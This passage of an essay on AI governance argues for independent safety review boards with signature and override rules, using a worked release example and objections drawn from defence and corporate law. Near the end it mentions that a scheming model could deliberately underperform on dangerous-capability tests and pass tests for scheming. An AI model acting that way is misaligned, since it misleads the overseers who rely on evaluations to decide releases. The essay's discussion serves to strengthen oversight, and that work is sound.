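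The US government has already blocked a model without any of these vetting plans. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards than the restricted Mythos model. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department cited national security and issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access worldwide.

The order did not follow a systematic evaluation. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions but did not explain why or say what had made the model safe.

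The main advantage of a block from outside is that the company's managers cannot overrule it, and Anthropic's could not overrule the directive. But the government had published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, so it was hard for outsiders to judge whether the directive should have been issued or lifted. By contrast, when a US Navy submarine is uncertified, the shipyard knows which test record is missing.

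Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, so he wonders whether the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Department of War. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. This weakens the suspicion of favouritism, but clear public criteria would have made it much easier to test.

### A sample charter

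A company could give its reviewers considerable power without waiting for Congress. A short charter might contain these rules:

1. Signature: nobody may put a model into general internal use, or release it, until the head of the review board signs that it meets the company's published conditions. Tests with reduced safeguards also need a signature.

2. Override: only the chief executive can overrule a refusal, in a signed statement that gives reasons and includes the refusal.

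3. Notice: every director and a regulator must receive the statement at least seven days before it takes effect. The directors can cancel it.

4. Expiry: an override lasts 60 days. The company must then withdraw the model unless the head of the board has signed or the directors have voted for an extension.

5. Budget and tenure: the directors appoint the reviewers for four-year terms and set their budget. Managers cannot dismiss them or cut their money.

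Suppose a company wants staff to start using a new model on 1 March and plans to release it publicly on 2 April. In late February, the reviewers discover that nobody has switched on its monitoring software. The head of the board does not sign off, and staff have to wait until engineers fix the problem on 11 March. If the board could only advise, staff could start on 1 March, and the reviewers would have to persuade someone to withdraw the model.

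Under the published conditions for public release, the model's filters may miss no more than 5 of 1,000 attempts to get help with biological weapons. In the final test they miss 12, so the head refuses to sign. The chief executive expects a rival to release a similar model soon and thinks the extra risk is small. She signs an override on 2 April, which requires her to explain in writing why 12 misses are acceptable when the company had promised no more than 5.

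The notice rule moves the earliest release to 9 April. The directors can use that week to question the head of the board and, if they are not satisfied, cancel the override. The regulator might have no power to stop the release, but it could compare the override with the company's public statements. Both state laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The directors let the override stand, and the company releases the model on 9 April. It now has until 8 June to fix the filters. By late May the filters miss only 3 attempts in 1,000, and the head signs. If the override had no expiry date, managers could have moved those engineers to the next model and left the filters alone. The Osprey program had no such deadline, and known risks stayed unfixed for years.

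The rule on budget and tenure matters most when the next model arrives. It prevents the chief executive from appointing a more agreeable reviewer or cutting the testing staff, as Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office.

The charter has limits. An expiry date is useless if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone can keep a copy. The company should therefore ban overrides for such releases. Directors who always side with the chief executive would also weaken the charter, although publishing the number of overrides each year would make this visible. The company could also repeal the charter. Including it in the published safety framework would give it legal force in California, and a rule that changes take effect only 30 days after publication would prevent a repeal just before a release.

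### Objections to a veto

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. The same argument applies to a veto. The sample charter's notice period adds seven days, about 6 per cent of the usual gap between major models. A long refusal would cause a much longer delay, which is why the charter allows an override. A law that applied to every company would solve much of the problem within one country, but not with foreign rivals. Government reviewers could also be too slow. Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years, while AI models come out every few months. A deadline for reviewers would help, as long as the model was not automatically released if they missed it.

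Independent reviewers may also know too little about the product. The people who understand a model best have usually helped to build it, and outsiders could block it over something trivial while missing a serious danger. Government evaluators have the same problem. Khan expects them to hire from AI companies, and therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period between jobs. Stix and colleagues offer a sensible compromise, in which insiders run the tests and people with less at stake make the decision. This works best when the tests give clear results, because otherwise the outsiders will still depend on the insiders to interpret them.

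Managers who need a particular test score have a reason to shape the evidence. If managers in the sample release had quietly dropped eight of the attempts that beat the filters, the test would have recorded 4 misses in 992 attempts instead of 12 in 1,000, and the model would have passed. The reviewers should therefore choose the attempts themselves and keep them secret from the product team. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own criteria and protect those criteria from gaming.

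Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model could also distort the evidence by deliberately doing badly on tests for dangerous abilities. They recommend testing for scheming first, but a model that schemed well enough might pass that test too, and a signature would not make up for tests that failed to work.

Some critics fear that a required signature would blur responsibility. OpenAI's federal proposal leaves deployment decisions with developers. Managers might relax if someone else had to approve their work, as happened with the Nimrod, when several organisations each relied on the others. The sample charter reduces this risk by having the head of the board certify only the published conditions, while the chief executive remains responsible for the release. Britain's personal duty holders serve a similar purpose. Courts could also refuse to treat a reviewer's signature as a complete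 defence when a model causes harm.

The remaining objection is that shareholders might sue if directors gave a staff reviewer absolute power to block the company's main product. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing a company. The sample charter avoids most of this legal risk because the directors make the final decision on an override. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to accept a delay.

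Directors' duties can also give companies a reason to strengthen safety reviewers. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. AI company directors who never hear that reviewers refused to approve a release could face a similar lawsuit, though the ruling does not require companies to give anyone a veto.
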